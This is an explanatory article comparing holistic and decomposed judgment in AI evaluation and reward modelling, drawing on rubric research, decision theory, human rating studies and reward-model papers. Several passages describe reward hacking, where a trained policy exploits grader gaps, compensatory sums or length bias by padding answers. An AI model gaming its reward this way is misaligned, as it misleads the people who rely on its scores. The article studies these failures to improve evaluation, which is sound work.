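# Judging whole outputs or separate parts in AI alignment methods

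## What it means to judge a whole or its parts

A person or AI model judging an AI system's output can read it from beginning to end and give it one verdict, or break it into pieces, check each piece separately and work out a result from those checks. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, use both methods to test and train models, and judges miss different mistakes depending on which method they use.

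Suppose an AI travel assistant plans a trip from Edinburgh to Athens with a change in Frankfurt. One checker confirms that the first flight exists, has seats and costs the amount listed in the plan. Another confirms the same for the second flight. A third confirms that the hotel has a room on the right nights, and a fourth adds up the prices and gets a total under the traveller's limit. All four checks pass, but the first flight lands in Frankfurt at 14:00 and the second leaves at 13:00, so the traveller can't reach Athens on this plan. Each checker did their own check correctly, but none of them was assigned to compare the two times.

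A person who read the whole itinerary would probably have noticed the problem. That person would be using *holistic judgment*, in which a judge sees a complete output and gives it one verdict or score. The four checkers were using *decomposed judgment*, in which somebody splits the task into parts or criteria, judges give a separate verdict on each, and a rule combines the verdicts into one result. This last step is usually called *aggregation*. In the Frankfurt case, the splitting failed, although the judging and aggregation worked. The plan has an *interaction error*, a fault that no single part shows because it lies in how the parts fit together or in what they jointly leave out.

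The "parts" can be pieces of the output or qualities of it, such as accuracy or tone. A written list of such criteria, usually with weights, is a *rubric*. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow a three-way scale from educational testing in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric grades several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Decomposed judgment covers both analytic and atomic rubrics.

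### Where the verdicts go

Many of these verdicts become training signals. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the *policy*) produces outputs, each output gets a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. People can't score millions of outputs by hand, so developers often collect a smaller set of human judgments, typically choices between two complete answers, and train a second model to predict them. This *reward model* then scores the policy's outputs. It is usually holistic, meaning that it gives a whole answer a single number. The decomposed alternative, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes it, uses a language model to check the answer against each criterion of a rubric, then combines the results into a single reward.

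Training makes grading mistakes much more harmful. A grader's fault that affects one output in a thousand can come to affect most of them, because the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. If the travel grader never compares landing times with departure times, and impossible connections are cheaper, a policy can learn to book them. This is *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls.

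Evaluators split outputs into parts mainly because outputs are becoming too long or too specialized for anyone to assess in one go. Few people can keep track of a very large code change or tell whether a long proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics is right. Many more can check whether a quoted figure appears in the source, or whether one line of a proof follows from the line before it. Evaluators hope that many of these easy judgments will add up to a hard judgment about the whole. This fails to the extent that the difficulty lies in how the parts fit together rather than in the parts themselves.

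### Rules for combining verdicts

The score of part i is sᵢ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its weight is wᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the pass mark t is 0.9 here. The table applies the common rules to two outputs. The first meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria but misses the only vital one. The second has twenty steps, each with a score of 0.95.

| Rule | Formula | Vital criterion missed | Twenty steps at 0.95 |
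|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | min(s₁, …, sₙ) | 0 | 0.95 |
| Product | s₁ × … × sₙ | 0 | 0.36 |
| All must pass | accept if every sᵢ ≥ t | reject | accept |
| Majority | accept if more than half of the sᵢ ≥ t | accept, 9 to 1 | accept, 20 to 0 |

Decision theorists call the weighted sum compensatory because strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) contrasts it with non-compensatory rules, under which a poor result on any critical dimension limits the total. The product behaves like these rules when any score is zero. A common version in decision analysis raises each score to the power of its weight before multiplying, and *PEJWAK* (2026), a paper on such rules, notes that a single zero still makes the total zero. But when the weights add up to 1, this version is a kind of average, so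 the twenty steps score 0.95 again.

Giving criteria equal weight doesn't guarantee them equal influence on the total score. If a judge's scores run from 0.1 for bad answers to 0.9 for good ones on one criterion, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 on another, the first criterion moves the total four times as much as the second. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* is about this problem. Turning each score into a yes or no and counting the yeses removes the difference in spread, but then many answers tie.

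If every part must pass, a judge can reject a correct whole because of a mistake about a single part. Suppose an argument has twenty steps, all correct, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps. If the mistakes are independent, the judge accepts the argument only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. To accept such arguments 90% of the time, the judge could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of correct steps.

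Majority voting can help when the judges all vote on the same step. If three judges check each step, each wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and the majority decides, the rate of wrong rejections per step drops to about 0.7%, and the whole argument passes about 86% of the time. This again assumes independent mistakes, which is optimistic for three copies of the same model. Majority voting across different criteria is riskier, because an output that meets nine trivial criteria would pass even if it failed a vital one.

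The choice of rule makes a large difference on real outputs. TravelPlanner, a benchmark of 1,225 trip requests, checks plans against eight common-sense constraints and five hard requirements, such as the budget. A plan is valid only if it satisfies all 13 (*HiMAP-Travel*, 2026). In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026) report that plans by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, satisfied 89% of the common-sense constraints when each constraint was counted separately, but only 35% of the plans satisfied all eight. If each of the eight constraints failed independently 11% of the time, about 39% of plans would satisfy them all, so most of the gap comes from requiring every constraint to pass in the same plan.

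*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with Gemini 2.5 Pro running a standard loop of reasoning and tool use. Its plans satisfied 80% of the common-sense constraints, but 30% of the plans satisfied all of those constraints, and 21% passed every check. If the failures had been independent, about 17% of plans would have had no common-sense faults, so the failures seem to have been concentrated in some of the plans. Both models are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to other models.

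Which system scores better can even depend on the rule. When Nimasha and colleagues added a loop that revised plans to fit the budget, the share of common-sense constraints satisfied fell from 89% to 81%, but the share of plans that passed every check rose from 25% to 35%.

### When a weighted sum measures value

Rubric rewards use a weighted sum by default, and decision analysts have relied on weighted sums for much longer. One study for the US Air Force added up 134 attributes to compare 43 proposed systems. Smith and Dyer (2021) cite that study in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* and also state when a sum is legitimate. With three or more attributes, a value function of the form v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) exists if and only if the attributes are *mutually preferentially independent*. Smith and Dyer credit this result to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1960 and to Ralph Keeney and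 Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook.

The condition is that preferences among any group of attributes must not depend on the levels at which the remaining attributes are fixed. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) states it in terms of trade-offs, requiring that how much of one attribute a person would give up for another not change when a third attribute changes. Cases where this fails are easy to find. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (Bouyssou and Pirlot) gives the example of a dinner where most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so no score for the wine alone can capture their preferences.

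Adding up part scores fails in the same way for the trip through Frankfurt. Suppose the second flight can leave at 13:00 or 17:00, with the hotel and the price the same. If the first flight lands at 10:00, the traveller prefers the 13:00 departure because the wait is shorter. If it lands at 14:00, the traveller prefers 17:00 because the 13:00 flight has already left. A sum needs one fixed value, v, for each departure. The early landing requires v(13:00) > v(17:00), and the late landing requires the reverse. Both can't hold, so no choice of weights or part scores will rank all these plans correctly.

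Even when independence holds, scoring parts separately can go wrong. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life at its quality, times the square root of its length in years, times a factor for consumption. These preferences satisfy independence, since taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But if asked for the halfway point in quality between 0.2 and 1, with nothing said about the other attributes, this person would naturally say 0.6. The quality score that belongs in the correct sum has its halfway point at about 0.45. Adding up scores based on the natural answers can therefore produce the wrong ranking. A judge who grades each criterion in isolation, on whatever scale feels right for it, runs much the same risk.

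Sums can still be useful. Keeney thought the simple forms could be good approximations even where the assumptions don't hold exactly. Modelling the interactions also gets harder as attributes are added, because the number of constants grows quickly. Keeney describes an early application in which twenty Air Force pilots judged how safe it was to land under different combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The formula that allowed these three attributes to interact needed eight scaling constants on top of the three separate scales. On the same pattern, ten attributes would need about a thousand constants.

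A simpler solution is to change the attributes. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many authors blame failures of independence on badly chosen attributes. For the trip, that means replacing the two clock times with the length of the layover. Choi and colleagues make such links between decisions explicit by writing each travel constraint as a scope, the set of decisions it involves, and a relation, the combinations of values it allows. "The hotel has a room" involves one decision, and "the second flight leaves after the first one lands" involves two. The budget check involves every item with a price, so it was already a relational check, and it worked because somebody thought to write it.

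Somebody has to do that for every relation that matters. Twenty parts have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, most of which are irrelevant. Chen and colleagues say a defining property of a rubric is that its criteria divide into mutually independent units, but writing criteria on separate lines doesn't make them independent.

### Four ways to fail with good parts

*Omission* is the simplest. Every item in the plan is fine, but something that should be there is missing, so no judge receives it. Choi and colleagues give the example of an itinerary by Gemini 2.5 Pro that had the traveller arrive at 9 a.m. but included no lunch, though each meal it did include could have passed inspection.

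In a *bad relation*, everything necessary is present, but two or more items don't fit together. The flights through Frankfurt are one case. Another from Choi and colleagues is a suggested restaurant that may well have been good but was in a different city from the traveller.

Changing the aggregation rule doesn't help in either case, because the minimum of four passes is still a pass, and so is their product. Catching the problem requires a better split or a judge who looks at the whole.

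*Compensation* does not fit neatly under interaction errors, because one of the part verdicts does show the failure, but the rule for combining the verdicts then hides it. A plan that misses one vital criterion out of ten equally weighted ones scores 0.9 under a sum, the same as if it had missed a trivial one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how, in training, an answer that fails a critical criterion can regain the lost reward by satisfying easier ones, and a policy that learns to do this is reward hacking.

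Giving vital criteria more weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Nimasha and colleagues combine a weighted total with a floor for each score. Their travel planner grades each plan out of 100 on five dimensions and accepts it only if the weighted total reaches 75 and no dimension falls below 60. "Constraint satisfaction" carries just 10% of the weight, so without the floor, a plan with zero there and full marks elsewhere would be accepted with a total of 90.

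*Accumulation* happens when every part is acceptable and the small doubts add up. Imagine a longer journey with six connections, each of which the traveller has a 90% chance of making. A checker who looks at any one of them will reasonably call it fine. If the delays are independent, the chance of making all six is 0.9⁶, about 53%. A minimum or an average of the six would still come out at 0.9, and only the product gives the traveller's real odds. (If one storm could delay all the flights together, the product would be too pessimistic.)

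*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a rule that deals with compensation and, more crudely, with accumulation. It computes a weighted sum and then multiplies it by either one or zero. Someone must first decide which criteria are essential. The multiplier is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but short of full marks. Otherwise it is one.

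### What holistic judges get wrong

One careful look at the whole doesn't solve all of this, because a judge who sees all of an output hasn't necessarily read all of it. Judges lose attention by page forty of a report or the fifth hour of rating, and their verdicts look the same whether or not they did. The reader who would "probably" have caught the Frankfurt connection is much less likely to catch it when the itinerary covers three weeks and eleven cities.

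Holistic judges also let one quality affect how they rate the others. Polished prose can make an argument seem sounder than it is, an example of the *halo effect*. Splitting by criteria doesn't automatically fix this, since one judge who fills in ten scores after reading the whole answer can carry the same impression into all ten. Judges can also show *length bias*, a tendency to prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. This bias is a bigger problem in a reward model than in a human rater, because the policy can exploit it by padding its answers.

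The remaining complaint about single verdicts is that nobody can audit them. Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) make this complaint in *SESSE* about language models that choose the better of two answers. The judge gives one letter to cover every dimension of quality, so when two judges disagree, or one judge changes its choice on a second run, nobody can tell which dimension they disagree on. Their alternative collects cases that the judge got wrong and has the judge turn them into narrow sub-questions. The judge then votes on each sub-question that applies to a new pair, and the majority decides. Anyone can recheck a single vote without redoing the rest.

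The audit trail came with some loss of accuracy. On pairs where the votes didn't tie, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better answer 93.3% of the time with sub-questions and 94.5% with one holistic verdict, a difference small enough to be chance. The weaker Flash Lite fell from 88% to 82%, a drop too large to be chance. At full depth, the method also needed about 282 model calls per pair, compared with one for the holistic judge. Lee and colleagues trace most of the losses on reasoning and code to things the sub-questions could not capture, such as whether a program compiles or whether a whole derivation is correct.

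## Human raters of talks, essays and translations

Psychologists compared overall ratings with ratings of separate qualities long before language models existed. People who build AI judges have borrowed both formats, along with some of the reasons for choosing between them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had language models grade one criterion at a time in their main runs, following advice that was originally based on a bias in human raters.

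### Impressions that spread

That bias is the halo effect, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike named in 1920 after studying how army officers rated their men. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the scores for physique and intelligence correlated at 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, though there's little reason to expect the two to be related. Intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership and at 0.64 with character. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives these figures from Thorndike's work. Thorndike thought correlations like these were too high and too even to be real. More likely, the judge had formed a general opinion of each cadet and let it influence every score.

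Raters may not notice that they are doing this. In a later experiment, people who had watched an unfriendly instructor also gave the instructor's other attributes low marks. They then insisted that those attributes had made them dislike the instructor, rather than the other way around.

High correlations can't prove a halo effect, though, because clever cadets may really be better leaders. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) makes this objection, adds that the harm from halo is often unclear, and proposes a moratorium on using such correlations as a measure in applied research.

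A better test is to change one quality and see which scores change. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, 605 participants scored a control version of a proposal, and about 200 scored a version with a riskier research approach. Lower scores are better. The average score for approach worsened from 2.26 to 4.33, as expected. But the score for environment (the place where the research would happen) also worsened, from 1.53 to 1.95, as did the scores for significance, innovation and the investigator. The change in the environment score looks like halo, because a risky plan could reflect badly on the investigator but less plausibly on the laboratory. The halo was fairly weak. The other four scores changed only 12% to 23% as much as the score for approach, so the separate scores still showed that the approach was the main problem.

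### Why simple sums beat experts

A judge who has scored the parts well can still combine them badly. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed five studies in which people predicted a number or a category from several measurements of each case. In one, an admissions committee at the University of Oregon rated applicants to a graduate programme, and faculty members later rated the students who got in. The committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the faculty's. An equally weighted sum of each student's test score, college grades and college's selectivity had a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, but the other studies show the same pattern.

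| Outcome to predict | Judges | Formula copying each judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

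The middle columns help explain why. To copy a judge, researchers fitted a weighted sum to the judge's predictions and used it in the judge's place. In all five studies, the copies were on average more accurate than the judges. A copy used the same information and roughly the same weights as the judge, but its weights stayed fixed, while a person may weigh grades heavily in one file and lightly in the next.

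Dawes and a colleague then tried weights of random size, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against. These did about as well as the copies, so the judges' particular weights can't have reflected much expertise. The judges did know which facts to look at and whether each should count for or against. Dawes concluded that people, and especially experts, are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. In one study Dawes cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a formula based on the same doctors' coded features did.

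Equal weights work only if the scores are on comparable scales, so Dawes standardized them first. A sum also requires that a higher value of each fact be always better or always worse, whatever the values of the others, though the others can change how much it matters. The experimenters had given each ellipse three values, i, j and k, for its size, shape and greyness, and defined its worth as ij + jk + ik. Every term in that formula is an interaction, but a plain sum of the three values still correlated with it at 0.97, because a higher value on any dimension was always better. A sum has much more trouble with the trip through Frankfurt, where a later departure is better or worse depending on when the first flight lands.

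Splitting a judgment also lets each person judge the parts they understand. When the Denver police wanted a new bullet in 1974, both sides in the public dispute argued about whole bullets, which left politicians judging ballistics and ballistics experts judging policy. Two researchers had the policymakers name what mattered, which was stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, and had the experts rate each bullet on each of these. Nobody could agree on how to weight the three ratings, so the researchers weighted them equally. The top-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the one then in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

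Dawes's results are a strong argument for using a rule to combine measurements. They are a weaker argument for rubrics in general, because the judges and the formulas in these comparisons worked from the same measurements. Somebody has to read an essay and score its parts first, and the total won't reflect anything those scores leave out.

### One rating or five for a talk

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, once refused to switch its reviewers from overall ratings to separate ones because nobody had compared the two on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, tested both formats at a scientific convention. Participants gave each talk either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria. Raters who used the five criteria agreed more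 closely in four of six sessions, and three of those differences were statistically significant. Raters of posters also agreed more closely when they gave separate ratings, but that difference could easily have been chance.

Raters who share a wrong impression will agree with each other and still be wrong. Some of the gain in agreement from scoring criteria separately may also come from averaging, since an odd rating on one of five criteria matters less than an odd overall rating. *Assessing the Reliability of the SICOT Orthopaedic Research Award Selection Process* fits this explanation. Eight committee members agreed poorly in two rounds of scoring, at 0.289 and 0.190 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but reached 0.528 on the projects' total scores. Agreement was higher on methodology alone, at 0.615, and much lower on clinical relevance, at 0.338. Adding a vague criterion to a clear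 one can undo some of the agreement gained by averaging.

In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) had participants rate colleges both overall and on each of four characteristics, and also choose between colleges in pairs. The combined separate ratings followed the four characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did, which is not very surprising because they were built from those characteristics. The paired choices provide better evidence, because choosing between two colleges is itself an overall judgment and might be expected to match the overall ratings better. The separate ratings matched these choices better than the overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60.

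Participants preferred giving overall ratings in all three experiments, including one about job applicants. Arkes and colleagues suspected that people prefer overall ratings because this format lets them use appealing but illegitimate criteria. In the job experiment, participants did generally distinguish more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics when giving separate ratings.

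The NIH later collected both kinds of score, with each application receiving scores on five criteria and an overall impact score. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) examined more than 123,700 applications from 2010 to 2013 and found that the overall score mainly followed the score for approach and, to a lesser extent, significance. This very unequal weighting may be sensible, because an excellent laboratory can't make up for an experiment that won't answer its question.

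### Marking errors in translations

Ratings of translations make it possible to separate the effect of splitting a judgment from that of using better judges. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-rated top entries from the 2020 round of WMT, a machine translation competition, with human translations mixed in anonymously. They rated ten competing versions of each of 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English.

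In their most detailed method, based on a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a professional translator reads each segment in the context of its document, highlights every error, and labels its type and severity, but doesn't give a score. A rule then adds up the penalties, with 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. A segment with one mistranslated phrase, one awkward phrase and one badly spaced comma would score 6.1, where 0 is perfect. But a missing comma that changes the meaning, as it would in "Let's eat, grandma", counts as a major error and adds 5 points.

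These weights were chosen partly for convenience. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart. After a pilot, they also had to put one holistic judgment back into the scheme, letting raters label a whole segment "non-translation", for 25 points, when it was too garbled to pick out individual errors.

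They compared this method with the competition's own scores and with single ratings from 0 to 6, given by crowd workers and by a separate group of professionals. The rankings for Chinese into English were as follows.

| Translation | Competition | Crowd, one rating | Professionals, one rating | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not scored | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
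| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| WeChat | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Tencent | 4 | 6 | 5= | 5 |
| OPPO | 7 | 4 | 5= | 6 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Professionals ranked the human translations first even when they gave a single rating, so error marking doesn't explain why those translations come first in the last column but not in the first. Replacing crowd workers with professionals on the same scale reversed the order of 17 of the 45 pairs. Having professionals mark errors instead of giving single ratings reversed none and only broke a tie. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the raters rather than the format, though the comparison is imperfect because three professionals rated each segment and only one crowd worker did.

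The German results show the same pattern, with smaller changes. Professionals reversed three pairs in the crowd's ranking, and one pair in the professionals' own ranking reversed when they marked errors. A human translation that linguists had paraphrased as much as they could came last of ten in the competition and fifth with the crowd, but third with professionals in both formats. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to rate.

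The two professional formats agree much less about individual segments. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was only about 0.5. Ignoring ties, the formats disagreed on about one pair in four. Averaging over a whole test set hides these disagreements, and Freitag and colleagues consider professionals' single ratings good enough for a competition. Someone training a model on scores for individual outputs can't rely on averages in the same way. The study also doesn't show which format is right when they disagree, because it uses the error-marking scores as its standard.

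Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking distinguishes better between systems of similar quality. Their example is DiDi and Tencent, which were only 0.04 points apart on the professionals' single ratings. The two systems' error scores, 5.48 and 5.19, were further apart, but on a longer scale. As a share of the distance between the best and worst machine systems, the gap is about 29% with single ratings and 35% with marked errors, a slim advantage for error marking given how close the figures are.

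Error marking has clearer benefits in translation. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement between raters of 0.584 for German and 0.412 for Chinese, significantly better than with single ratings. Developers can also use the marks to see what to fix. For German, the marks showed that the eTranslation system was fluent but less accurate, while Tohoku University's system was average in fluency and outstanding in accuracy. Raters still differed in severity, and the harshest rater of the Chinese translations gave about 1.8 times as many penalty points as the most lenient.

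Omissions are easier to catch in translations than in most other outputs because the rater can compare the translation with the source text. They made up 8.6% of the errors in Chinese-to-English translations. Inconsistencies are harder to catch because a rater may have to remember how an earlier segment translated the same term. The two inconsistency categories made up only 1.1% of the errors in translations from Chinese and 0.4% in translations into German. The translations may have been that consistent, or raters going through one segment at a time may have missed some inconsistencies.

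### Ten scores for one essay

Essay graders use both holistic and analytic rubrics. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) studied 140 English essays, nearly all by second-language learners. Eighty trained raters had scored the essays both overall and on ten separate aspects, ranging from accuracy and logicality to willingness to communicate. Bannò and colleagues kept the 12 most consistent raters, corrected for how harsh each one was, and combined their scores.

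The overall scores were almost interchangeable with the reported separate scores, with rank correlations of 0.993 for complexity, 0.982 for logicality and 0.976 for willingness to communicate. If these three scores were the rubric, almost any choice of positive weights would rank the essays in about the same order as one of the scores alone.

A halo effect may explain part of this, especially since the raters were told to give the overall score first. Averaging 12 raters reduces their individual errors, but not a halo effect they share. But people who write complex English also tend to argue more clearly, and Bannò and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

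They found that an overall score could predict a particular quality better than a score for that quality did. Overall scores from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, correlated at 0.927 with human scores for complexity, while its direct complexity scores correlated at 0.848. For willingness to communicate, the correlations were 0.910 and 0.340 respectively. Single human raters showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with 0.763 against 0.737 for complexity. A developer who checked an AI grader's ten scores only by correlating each one with human scores could therefore mistake a good overall grader for one that can tell ten qualities apart.

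The 12 raters also agreed more closely on the overall score than on any of the ten qualities. This is consistent with the results for conference talks, where Arkes and colleagues compared an overall rating with five ratings combined. Several narrow scores added together can be more reliable than an overall score even if each narrow score is less reliable on its own.

To find out whether the separate scores contained information of their own, Bannò and colleagues standardized the ten scores, averaged them for each essay, and looked for qualities that were unusually far below or above that average. They then tested how well a single human rater or a model could find these relative weaknesses and strengths, using a 0 to 100 measure that counts false alarms more heavily than misses. Flagging everything would score about 12. A single human rater averaged 31 for weaknesses and 35 for strengths,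 and GPT-4.1 averaged 34 and 32. The humans had some advantage because their own scores had helped to set the reference. The separate scores did contain some extra information, but a single human or model could recover only a modest part of it. Two human raters combined did better than all three models tested, on average across the ten qualities.

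## Reward models with one overall score or several part scores

Developers who train AI models on human judgments choose between the same formats as the people who rated talks and essays. Most ask people which of two answers is better overall, because people usually find comparing answers easier than scoring one.

### How choices become scores

Developers usually train a holistic reward model with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952. It turns the difference between the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the chance that a person prefers A to B:

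P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Suppose the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 82%. Training tries to reduce the loss, −ln P, where P is the predicted chance of the choice the person made. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.20, and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order, about 4.5 times as hard.

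The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. As Wang, Dong and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2* (2024), an answer that scores 4 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. The formula also doesn't require human values to be a single number. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation to a more complex process.

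When an annotator chooses between two answers, the label doesn't record why. Suppose somebody asks for the three most common gases in the atmosphere. Answer A is a short list of nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. Answer B correctly puts argon third, but only after two paragraphs about the weather. The annotator might pick A because it is brief, because it has a confident tone, or because they don't know about argon, and the dataset would contain the same label in each case.

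The reward model has to make up for this by finding patterns across many similar pairs, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). Any feature that tends to be more common in winning outputs, including length, can then earn a higher score. More data won't fix a mistake that annotators share, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

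### Rewards for each sentence and type of error

One remedy is to ask people where and how an answer goes wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the errors in answers that a small language model wrote from a few reference passages. They then trained three reward models. The first gives each piece of a sentence +1 if it is free of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, and −1 if not. The second gives each sentence +1 or −1 depending on whether its facts are correct. The third scores the whole answer for completeness, because missing information has no location to mark, so the method is still partly holistic. They trained this third model on pairs of answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

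The rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness have weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, and the policy receives each one at the end of the text it applies to. One example asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence of the answer wrongly claims that it takes longer, so it earns 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for accuracy. The second sentence explains this by saying, accurately, that water boils at a lower temperature there, and it earns 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for accuracy. The whole answer earns another 0.3 for completeness.

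These rewards add up to +0.9 for an answer that gets the question wrong. The second sentence states a true fact that supports the opposite conclusion, so this is a bad relation as well as compensation. A holistic reward model gives the same answer −0.35. The numbers are invented for illustration. The false sentence still gets its own negative reward, so the policy has some reason to avoid it.

In the real experiment, annotators compared two policies' answers to 200 questions. One policy was trained this way and the other on overall preferences. Annotators preferred the fine-grained policy's answer in 30.5% of cases and the other's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. That's 61 wins to 49, a difference that could easily be chance. The fine-grained policy had a clearer advantage on completeness alone, at 19.5% to 9.5%, and it also made fewer errors of the other two types. Improving all three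 parts had at most a modest effect on which answer annotators preferred overall.

The narrow judgments were easier to learn. The completeness model picked the right answer from a pair 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the overall-preference model, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Both were trained on only about 2,800 questions, so the overall-preference model is a weak example of a holistic reward model. Annotation took about six minutes per question in either format.

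The separate rewards also conflicted. When Wu, Hu and colleagues halved the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became nearly half again as long and the share of sentences that passed the factual check rose from 76% to 86%, but the share of pieces that passed the relevance check fell from 64% to 43%. The policy copied long stretches of the reference passages when they removed the relevance reward, and wrote short, direct answers with many invented facts when they removed the factual reward instead.

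Another experiment in the same paper split the reward only by position in the text. The task was to continue a prompt without toxic language, and an existing classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1. The holistic reward used only the score of the finished text, while the fine-grained reward used the score of the text so far after every sentence and equaled the drop since the previous score. The sum of these fine-grained rewards is the starting score minus the final one, because the intermediate scores cancel. This sum differs from the holistic reward only by a constant.

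Even so, toxicity was 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with the single reward, and sentence rewards also produced more fluent text. The policy learned more from the same judgment because it received it sentence by sentence. Splitting the reward this way also still catches any error in how the parts interact that the holistic grader would catch, because the grader evaluates all the text so far at each step.

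### Scores for separate qualities

Other developers rate the whole answer on several separate qualities. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness for about 37,000 samples in *HelpSteer*. They wanted to record what made an answer helpful, so that reward models would be less likely to score answers highly just for being long. The later *HelpSteer2* dataset has ratings from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes for 21,362 answers. The reward model outputs a number for each attribute, and training reduces the squared difference between each number and the human rating.

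As with the essays, some scores were nearly interchangeable. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943. Raters agreed well on both (about 0.79, where 1 is perfect) but much less on coherence (0.43), the attribute closest to how the parts of an answer fit together. That may be partly because coherence averaged 3.6 out of 4, which left few differences for raters to agree on.

ArmoRM, a reward model introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), predicts 19 attribute scores. A small *gating network* takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 weights that add up to 1. The final reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

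The weights on the part scores can change which answer gets the higher overall score. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and answer B scores 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. If the prompt is a maths problem and the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, A wins by 0.76 to 0.42. If the prompt asks for something dangerous and the weights are swapped, B wins by 0.78 to 0.34.

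Most of the 19 scores tended to rise with verbosity, so any positive weights would have favoured long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple that brought that score's correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. They trained the gating network, which sets how much each attribute counts, on people's choices between complete answers, again with the Bradley-Terry formula.

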